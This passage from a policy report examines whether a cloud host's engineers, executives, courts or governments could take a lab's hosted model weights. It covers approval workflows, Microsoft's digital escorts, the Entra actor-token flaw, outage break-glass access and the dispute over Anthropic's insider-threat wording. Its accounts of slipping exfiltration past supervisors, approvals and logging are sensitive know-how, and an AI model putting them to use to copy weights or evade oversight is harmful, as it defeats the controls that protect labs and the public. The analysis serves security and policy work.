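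Some newer designs limit what an emergency override can access. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes an override that releases only the health records relevant to the patient's apparent condition, with a signed token that sets the scope and duration of access. Model weights are harder to divide into relevant and irrelevant parts. But if a host has split a large model across several machines, access to one machine might expose only a fraction of the model.

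Brucker and Petritsch also describe emergency policies that remove permissions. The system then allows an action only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it. A host could use both kinds of emergency policy during an outage, letting more engineers log in while blocking large transfers out of the affected machines.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A second person's approval is meant to prevent harm that later review can't repair, but it only works if that person understands the request. In July 2025, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had relied on supervisors who often did not understand the requests.

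The US Defense Department required the people handling its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft employed engineers worldwide, including in China, and a former manager told ProPublica that hiring enough Americans to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. The company instead used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked on the government's systems under the foreign engineers' direction.

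An engineer in China would open a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a software fix, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system after only limited inspection.

One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. In January 2025, the contractor advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

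Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a program called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, an escort would have no idea. He still saw some value in the arrangement, because it produced a recording and a witness, and he thought a foreign engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts were trained in protecting data and in the specific commands they used. It cited other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviews requests, but would not explain how that review worked. A reviewer who approves a repair in advance may never see the exact commands that the escort later pastes in. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had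 used the system to attack the government.

Within three days of the story, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers to support the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to a ProPublica podcast quoted in Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. In September, the Pentagon banned technology suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

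Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers. The department's own technology agency struggled to find anyone who had heard of the escorts. A lab may also have to judge a host's procedures from a document the host wrote, and the Defense Department seems to have missed how the work was done despite having far more leverage than most customers.

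The case applies quite directly to model weights. A lab employee who receives a Lockbox or Access Approval request sees a reason and a resource, but may know little about how the host's engineers repair that service. If she approves it and somebody supervises the session, the supervisor has to spot a memory-copying command among hundreds of lines of legitimate repair work. Banning engineers in one country, or recording what engineers do, doesn't give the supervisor the knowledge to spot it.

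### A route around the approval system

Even a well-informed approver can't block access that doesn't require approval. In September 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed such a route into Microsoft's identity system, Entra, in *One Token to rule them all*. The route involved actor tokens, not an emergency procedure. Microsoft's internal services used these digital passes to act on behalf of users when they communicated with one another.

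An older interface to Entra did not properly check which customer a token belonged to, so somebody could have used a token from one organisation to act as a user in another, even a Global Administrator. Customers' own sign-in restrictions did not apply to these tokens.

The logging was also weak. Customers got no record when somebody obtained a token, and the older interface did not log what its users read. The logs did record changes to a customer's settings, but under the name of the administrator the intruder was impersonating. Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft in July 2025. The company fixed it within days and found no sign of abuse in its internal records.

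The flaw could have been very serious for a lab that kept its weights in its own Azure account, because a Global Administrator can take control of the organisation's Azure subscriptions, including their storage and virtual machines. Customer Lockbox would not have helped, because Azure would have treated the intruder as the lab's own administrator rather than as a Microsoft engineer. A key service outside Azure that required attestation might still have protected the stored weights.

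The case shows that a host's list of approval exceptions can be accurate and still leave out a way in. The engineers who write such a list know about the routes they designed for people, but they may not think of a token that one program gives another, especially if it works only because of a bug. The case doesn't show that similar tokens could reach the base models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, since those are in Microsoft's production systems rather than in a customer's account.

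### When security controls slow the repair

Tight controls can also do harm. Peisert and Bishop (2010) point out in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that giving people too little access effectively denies them the service they need to do their jobs. During an outage, those people may be the only ones who can restore service for everybody else.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who led Facebook's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, a command that engineers issued to assess the network's capacity accidentally disconnected the company's data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The failure also made Facebook's internet addresses unreachable, which broke many of the tools engineers would have used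 to investigate.

Facebook's separate emergency network failed too, so the company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment inside was designed to be hard to change even for someone standing next to it. Getting people in and able to work took extra time, though Janardhan did not say how much. He still thought better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

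Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar problem on 18 November 2025, when a faulty configuration file caused a global outage. In *Code Orange: Fail Small*, published that December, Cloudflare wrote that its security systems had kept some employees from the tools they needed, and that other tools depended on services that were down. The company promised to improve its break-glass procedures.

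Cloudflare customers who weren't already logged in also could not use its control panel to change their settings. The login page used a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and the outage had disabled that product. During a large AWS outage a month earlier, a faulty account system blocked legitimate customers from AWS's support site, according to AWS.

These failures can block customer approval, because an approver needs a working way to receive and answer requests. If an outage disables the host's login system, a lab that is willing to approve access might have no way to do so. Microsoft's and Google's exceptions for outages solve this problem, but they also remove the lab's veto.

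The failures at Facebook and Cloudflare were in network and configuration systems, which engineers could repair without reading protected data. They are good arguments for fast emergency access to routers, login systems and deployment tools, but much weaker ones for letting an engineer open the memory of a server that holds a lab's weights. A host could have generous emergency rules for network and configuration systems and strict rules for access to that memory. The separation isn't perfect, since someone who controls the network may also be able to remove a limit on outgoing data.

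More approval steps would not have prevented most of these failures. The hospitals had too many exceptions because their normal rules did not fit the work, and stricter rules might have produced more overrides. Microsoft's escorts already handled the foreign engineers' commands but often couldn't judge those commands. The actor tokens bypassed any approval step. At Facebook and Cloudflare, another step would have kept engineers out longer.

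## Could staff or executives of a cloud company take hosted weights?

An engineer acting alone would find it hard to take hosted weights from a well-run cloud company, and even harder to do it unnoticed. Executives could probably do it if they were willing to risk prison and the company's reputation, because they control the building, the approval system and the people who monitor that system. There appears to be no public case of a host's staff or executives taking a lab's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because a lab that cannot see the host's logs might never learn of a theft.

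### An engineer, a group and the executives

An engineer acting alone faces nearly every control described so far. She usually can't approve her own request, her permission expires, and a central system she doesn't run keeps a copy of the log. She can't log in to AWS's Nitro machines at all. Her best opportunity is a real fault, because her colleagues would approve her access in good faith and a reviewer would later find a sound reason for it. She would still have to get a terabyte or more out of the data centre, and she would probably fail if the host limits outgoing traffic and somebody answers the alarm. Without such a limit, the transfer may take less than an hour.

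A colleague's approval is no safeguard if the colleague is part of the plot. The difficulty of the theft then depends on how many more people the plotters must recruit, and from how many separate teams. At AWS, they would need accomplices in both the team that grants access and the team that monitors it. At Google, they could hide a weight-copying program in a software release only if a code owner joined the plot or was fooled by it.

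If the lab rents the machines and has turned on customer approval, one of the approvers works for the lab. A group inside the cloud company would have to deceive that person or wait for an outage that lets the company skip the approval request. If the cloud company runs the model as its own service, everyone known to approve access works for the cloud company.

Executives can change the rules that bind everyone else. They can reassign the monitoring team, order a software update signed with the company's own key, or have technicians open a server in a building the company owns. An executive acting alone would have a harder time, because she probably has no access to the machines herself and would have to ask subordinates for something very odd. The threat is serious when the company's leaders want the weights and assign people they trust to take them.

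Controls held by outsiders still work against executives to some extent. A lab that releases its decryption key only after attestation can withhold it from an altered server, even if an executive ordered the alteration. This does not protect a server that is already running from a physical attack. The law and the contract also still apply, and someone carrying out the order might report it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so each could gain from studying a rival's weights. The motive varies by lab. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it would have little reason to steal them, but it has no similar publicly known licence for Claude.

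### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Habryka argued that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised more security than its hosts could deliver.

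The promise concerned models that need "ASL-3" protection, a set of safeguards Anthropic applies to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's list of attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees".

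Habryka reasoned that corporate espionage teams must include any that worked for Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He thought Claude's weights were probably in ordinary data centres, without the precautions used for secret government work, because Claude was available in so many of these companies' regions. With a senior executive's approval, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to a server, alter the access records and copy the weights from memory. Anthropic and Pattern Labs had described what a data centre would need to prevent this, most of which was not standard practice. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, although he did not think the decision to use these hosts was especially reckless.

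Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

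Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was out of scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible. If ASL-3 was not meant to stop a host's executives, Anthropic can apply the full ASL-3 protections at every host and still leave its weights exposed to them.

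### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 does not have to stop. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or "can request time-limited access" to them. A "basic" insider, whom ASL-3 must stop, has no persistent access and cannot request time-limited access.

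Despite the word "sophisticated", this definition does not depend on skill. A host's just-in-time system lets engineers request time-limited access, so if host staff count as insiders at all, the engineer in the three-in-the-morning example would be a sophisticated insider, as would every colleague who could make the same request. The exclusion would then cover most of the people approval workflows are meant to control.

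If a cloud company's staff don't count as insiders, an organised team of them falls under corporate espionage, which Anthropic promised to stop. A lone engineer at a cloud company doesn't fit neatly into any of the listed groups, but still seems to be among the "most attackers" in the general promise.

Karnofsky thought it natural to count anyone with authorised access as an insider, and cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA for a similar usage. A commenter in the same discussion noted that RAND's report on securing weights refers in one place to insider threats "(e.g., company employees)". This seems to imply that others can be insiders too, but the commenter added that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else. Habryka said that the five to fifteen people he had asked, many with some background in security, shared his reading, and he was 75% confident that a neutral third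 party would too.

Anthropic's wording mostly supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not much affect the risk. That argument makes sense for Anthropic's own staff, whose number Anthropic knows and controls, but is much less convincing for the staff of three of the world's largest companies.

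Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka and others he had asked had imagined 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the excluded group.

Karnofsky then said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process weights. Habryka replied that his original complaint then applied again, because an executive with no authorised access to the weights would no longer be exempt. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

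Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy settled any unintended ambiguity, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next update. Anthropic's reading therefore determined how the company behaved, but it did not change what outsiders could reasonably have understood from the text. Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger than Anthropic's. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on its technical and contractual arrangements with its hosts, which neither side could discuss in public.

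Some people objected to the change when Anthropic made it, about a week before it announced that ASL-3 protections were active. One objection was that criminals commonly break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that isn't protected against its insiders may not be well protected against criminals either. The same applies to a host, because a thief could steal its operators' credentials.

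### Could a team with physical access succeed?

Habryka's argument also depends on how easily a team inside the building could get the weights out. One participant in the discussion answered that physical access to a machine is not enough to bypass the controls of a competently built cloud. He cited AWS's Nitro System, which has no operator login and was reviewed by NCC Group. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He thought a mildly sophisticated security team could take unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Claude.

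Nitro is a good safeguard against an engineer acting alone, but a weaker one against executives, because NCC Group did not examine the physical security of AWS's data centres and gave no assurance about later changes to the design. Nitro also does not protect the copies at Google and Microsoft. However, Habryka did not demonstrate an attack on the hardware that runs Claude, so the claim that such an attack would be fairly easy remains an informed opinion.

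Another critic objected that Habryka had looked only for a technical guarantee. Guards, vetting, separated duties and inspections can reduce the risk from insiders without such a guarantee, and Anthropic might be checking that its hosts maintain these measures. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see the hosts' camera footage or get tamper-proof records of who had touched the machines. Even if it could, he added, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right servers.

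Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three hosts had a corporate espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the following year. He presented both figures as guesses and did not derive them from data on past thefts. A critic replied that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison and that the damage to Microsoft would be permanent. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely but compared it to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company took an enormous risk for what he thought was a smaller gain.

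Even a 6% chance would matter a lot to a lab whose weights are among its most valuable assets. Karnofsky replied that ASL-3 had a narrower purpose. He was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups getting a dangerous model, and he did not think theft by Amazon or Google would add much to that risk given what models could do at the time. He added that Anthropic would still treat such a theft as a security incident, even though it had not promised in its policy to prevent it.

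### What Anthropic says about hosts now

Anthropic's most specific public statement about hosts predates the dispute. In its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic wrote that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including insider threat protections, audit logging, role-based access, code review by several people and "access approval controls for model deployments". These requirements are part of its standard for protecting model weights, so they cover more than customers' prompts.

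Anthropic has set conditions on how partners control access to its models, though the cloud companies' own documents do not mention these conditions. Anthropic did not say who must approve access, so a host might meet the requirement by having one of its managers approve an engineer's request, with no one at Anthropic involved. Anthropic also did not describe how it checks that partners comply, or say whether the requirement has an exception for outages.

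Its rule for its own staff is clearer. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. If "equivalent" means that hosts must do the same, opening the weights at Amazon or Google would also take two operators acting together.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. It does not define "insider" or state whether a host's staff are insiders. It also drops version 2.2's requirement that Anthropic document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment. The officer responsible for the policy must still review major contracts, including deployment partnerships,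 for consistency with it.

The strictest language on insiders in version 3.4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends preventing even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the developer's own chief executive, but the recommendation does not mention the chief executive of the company that owns the servers.

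Anthropic also recommends that developers at that stage protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet this standard without defending its weights against them.

Anthropic is more candid about present limits in its risk reports. In February 2026, it wrote that it had designed its programme to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors". It again excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as in 2025, explaining that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In the changelog, it had instead argued that such protection was not warranted. The report still used both terms that had caused the dispute, without specifying which applies to a spy employed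 by a host.

The same report lists ten notable controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights, and technical rules against writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Most restrict Anthropic's own employees, devices and accounts, but a host's technician can open a server without an Anthropic laptop or login. The limits on outgoing data could still help, but only if they cover the host's machines and the host's staff cannot lift them.

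According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next risk report kept the exclusion and stated that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher bar. Anthropic also expected weights to become harder to protect. It was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity, and thieves would have more reason to steal weights as other ways of copying a model's abilities became harder. In the public version, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten listed controls and did not identify which six.

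### RAND's levels and other companies' frameworks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the most widely used scale for comparing such promises. It defines five security levels by which attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who attack easy targets. Level 3 adds organised cybercriminals and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard is named after level 5.

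Insiders thus become a central concern only at level 3. RAND recommends that labs set up insider-threat programmes, keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and authorise fewer people to access them. A lab that serves its model from dozens of regions at three hosts will find the advice about copies particularly hard to follow. Each host also adds its own operators who might reach the weights, and the lab cannot reduce their number by changing its own permissions.

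Most leading developers have published frameworks with some commitment of this kind. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR found that every policy it compared promised to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. The promises differ in how they treat insiders:

- Microsoft, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), promises to protect models that it rates as high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. This is close to RAND's level 3.
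- Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), refers to RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.
- OpenAI, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires a set of security controls before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and stricter ones during development if a model reaches "Critical".
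- Amazon, in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), promises measures against unauthorised access to the weights of its own models once they pass a critical threshold.

Google chose level 2 for some dangerous models, so its framework does not, by itself, require protecting them against insiders. Google's descriptions of code review and staff approval suggest that its internal access rules may well be stricter than the framework.

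All four companies wrote these frameworks mainly about models they develop themselves. Amazon's commitment to protect its own models' weights does not cover Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft's commitment on insider threats does not obviously extend to another lab's model on its servers. The same security teams and data centres may protect both a host's own weights and its partners' weights, but the host could meet its published framework while treating partners' weights less strictly. A lab that wants a commitment about its own weights therefore has to get it in a contract.

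### What known insiders have taken

The best-documented insider theft at a company with a large cloud business was by Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Justice Department. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The charges did not concern model weights.

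Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, and Google discovered it months after the main uploads had ended. Prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The method would not work for weights, because a terabyte of data is too large to paste into notes. But the case shows that an employee can evade monitoring for a long time at a company with strong security, and that a colleague may help with a small deception.

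An earlier case at Google is closer to the misuse of emergency access. In 2010, the company dismissed a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep its services running, for looking into users' accounts with access he legitimately had for his job. Google said afterwards that it was spending much more time auditing its logs. The case involved private data rather than model weights, and Google's controls have become much stricter since.

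Weights have leaked through another company's employee at least once. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an early customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had shared that model fairly freely, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a large cloud company would protect a closely guarded one. But it shows that a lab's rules for its own staff don't protect weights once another company's employees have them.

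In a less serious incident in 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For several weeks, the key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights.

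## Can a court or government obtain hosted weights without the lab's approval?

A court or government could probably obtain hosted weights without the lab's approval in some circumstances, but the main legal powers are largely untested for weights. Much depends on who receives the order, because a lab can contest an order it receives, whereas a host may have to comply without telling the lab.

No well-known public case appears to exist in which a court or government made a lab or host hand over a model's weights. One could still exist out of public view, because courts seal many warrants, intelligence agencies classify their orders, and a ruling on evidence can go unnoticed in a long lawsuit. The closest public cases concern training data and chat logs. In February 2026, the Pentagon made the closest threat when it told Anthropic that it might use a Korean War-era law to get Claude on its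 own terms.

### Lawsuits between private parties

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Weights are electronic data, so a court could order a lab to produce them if the request were proportionate to the needs of the case.

Courts have already ordered labs to produce other closely guarded material. In a copyright suit against Meta, authors asked for the data used to fine-tune its Llama models. According to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025), the judge accepted that they could not prove the data contained their books without having it. The judge required them to show only that the search was "a worthwhile endeavor", and granted part of their request. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a similar dispute over the data behind GPT-4, in which OpenAI had to produce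 training data. In January 2026, a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed, the National Law Review reports.

The same reasoning could extend to weights. An author who claims that a model memorised her book might argue that she can't prove it without examining the model. A judge might well find a full copy unnecessary, because the author can test the model by sending it prompts, which doesn't work for a training dataset. If experts did need to examine the weights, a lab could propose hosting the inspection on its own machines, under the arrangement American courts already use for valuable source code. The other side's experts inspect the code on an isolated computer and leave with a few printed pages.

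A litigant could also subpoena the host, though a lab that rents its machines may be better protected in this case. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by online services, to bar providers from giving private litigants the contents of customers' communications. Weights in a lab's own storage account might count as such contents, but a copy that the host uses to run its own managed model service might not. The host could then have to produce that copy unless someone persuaded the judge otherwise. The lab could object that the weights are a trade secret, but only if it learned of the subpoena in time.

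Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete models it had built from users' photos. Such an order deprives the developer of its weights without giving anyone else a copy.

### Criminal investigations and the CLOUD Act

The Stored Communications Act also governs how American investigators get customers' data from a cloud company. They normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored files, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime.

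*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that users' prompts and a model's answers count as contents under the Act. Investigators have already served warrants on OpenAI and xAI for information about their users. The paper's argument is about conversations rather than weights, but the Act defines an electronic communication to include the transfer of "data" of any nature. A lab that uploads a weights file to rented storage transfers data, and the host keeps the file on the lab's behalf. A court could therefore plausibly treat the file as contents and require a warrant.

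The Act applies less clearly to a managed model service. Its rules on remote storage and processing cover data that a provider holds solely to provide those services to a customer, but AWS holds its copy of Claude's weights to sell answers to other companies. If the Act doesn't cover that copy, the weights may be easier to obtain, because prosecutors could try a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. The lab might argue that the US Constitution still requires a warrant, and no court appears to have decided the question.

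A criminal warrant is poorly suited to a government that just wants a powerful model, because the weights have to be evidence of a crime. They might be evidence if someone stole them and stored a copy on a rented server, but the lab would probably welcome that warrant. If someone used a model to commit fraud, investigators would usually want the conversations, not the weights.

Weights stored abroad can still be subject to American legal demands. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The Act doesn't define "control", and American courts have disagreed about its meaning in other contexts. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can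 do so in practice.

Under either test, a host would struggle to deny controlling an unencrypted copy of a model on its own servers in Dublin or Tokyo. The answer is less clear for AWS's Nitro machines, because AWS could argue that it has no practical ability to obtain weights from them. A government lawyer would reply that AWS owns the machines and writes their software.

The CLOUD Act also lets foreign governments that have an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do, send orders directly to American providers. These orders cannot target American companies, so Britain could not use its agreement to get the weights of a lab incorporated in the United States. A French lab that used an American host would lack that protection.

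Investigators who serve a warrant on a host don't have to tell the customer. The host may tell the customer unless a court forbids it, which a court can do if the warning might endanger somebody, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm the investigation. Under US Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors normally seek bans of no more than a year. Under separate guidance from that year, they should request a company's data from the company itself where practical, unless this would compromise the investigation. An established lab would therefore probably receive the request itself, though prosecutors could still go to the host if they suspected somebody at the lab.

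A host can ask the court to cancel or narrow a warrant. The lab can also object once it learns of the warrant, but if a court has barred the host from disclosing it, the lab may not find out until long after the host has handed over the file. The CLOUD Act added an objection for cases in which handing over data would break a partner country's law, but it applies only to customers who are not American and don't live in the United States.

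### Section 702 and intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, and required American providers to help. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and agencies' directives to providers remain in force until they expire.

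The court that oversees Section 702 surveillance reportedly approved a year of it in March. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that it can continue until 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

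US intelligence agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States, so they could not lawfully use it to target OpenAI or Anthropic for their weights. A foreign lab, such as Mistral in France, is more exposed. If it kept weights in an account with an American host, an agency looking for foreign intelligence might argue that the weights were among the lab's stored communications. No court appears to have publicly ruled on this argument.

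The host must keep the surveillance secret, so the lab would not learn of it through the directive. Only the host could object, by challenging the directive before the surveillance court. The government can ask the same court to enforce the directive, and the court can punish a host that disobeys.

The transition rules preserve providers' protection from lawsuits after the repeal, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators expected providers to resist for fear of losing it. In 2008, the surveillance court decided that directives under an earlier law with similar transition rules remained in effect after that law expired.

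If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the current authorisation ends. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A lab controlled by a foreign government might meet that test, but an ordinary private company in Paris probably would not.

### The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's threat

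The Defense Production Act gives the US president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Unlike a warrant, an order under this law requires no suspicion of a crime, so it suits a government that wants the model itself.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes several powers that the act gives the government. The government regularly uses the first to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The second lets it require a company to accept a contract, and the third lets it "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that the president considers necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, though it redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. A separate part of the law lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used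 it to require reports from AI companies, including on who held their models' weights and how the weights were protected, but did not demand the weights themselves.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials threatened to invoke the Act and use the software even if Anthropic did not agree.

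Public accounts don't show that the Pentagon asked for the weights. Rozenshtein considered whether it could demand the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, or order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. He thought the law's broad wording arguably favoured the government on the first demand. Retraining would be harder to justify because a retrained Claude looks like a new product, and it is disputed whether the government can force a company to make something it doesn't already supply. By default, the regulations let companies reject orders for such items.

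An order to hand over weights would fall between these two demands. The weights already exist, and the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and related technical information. But a lab that sells only access to its model could argue it doesn't supply weights to anyone. That argument would be weaker if the lab had supplied them to a cloud company, even under strict conditions.

The government might also make its demand directly to the host. AWS already runs Claude on its own machines, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models. A host would have less reason to resist than the lab, though nothing public suggests that the Pentagon considered this. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order under it, which could defeat a lab's breach-of-contract claim against the host. The lab might still claim compensation from the government for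 taking its property, but this would not restore its control over the model.

A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties. According to Rozenshtein, the company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. A lab ordered to hand over weights would need the court to act before delivery, because the government might otherwise copy them before the court ruled.

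Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since ruled differently on the two laws the Pentagon used to do this. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of the company, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

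Neither court decided whether the government could seize a model, though the appeals court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), helps explain why the Pentagon might want to. One reason the Pentagon gave for excluding Claude was Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", which wouldn't be a concern if the government had its own copy. But the court also observed that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". A seized copy would soon fall behind newer models, and the government would need the lab's help, or another seizure, to catch up.

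Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Rozenshtein also wrote that the latest extension of the Defense Production Act ran through September 2026. Congress has presumably extended it again, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was still planning to use the Act for fuel production in October.

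### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

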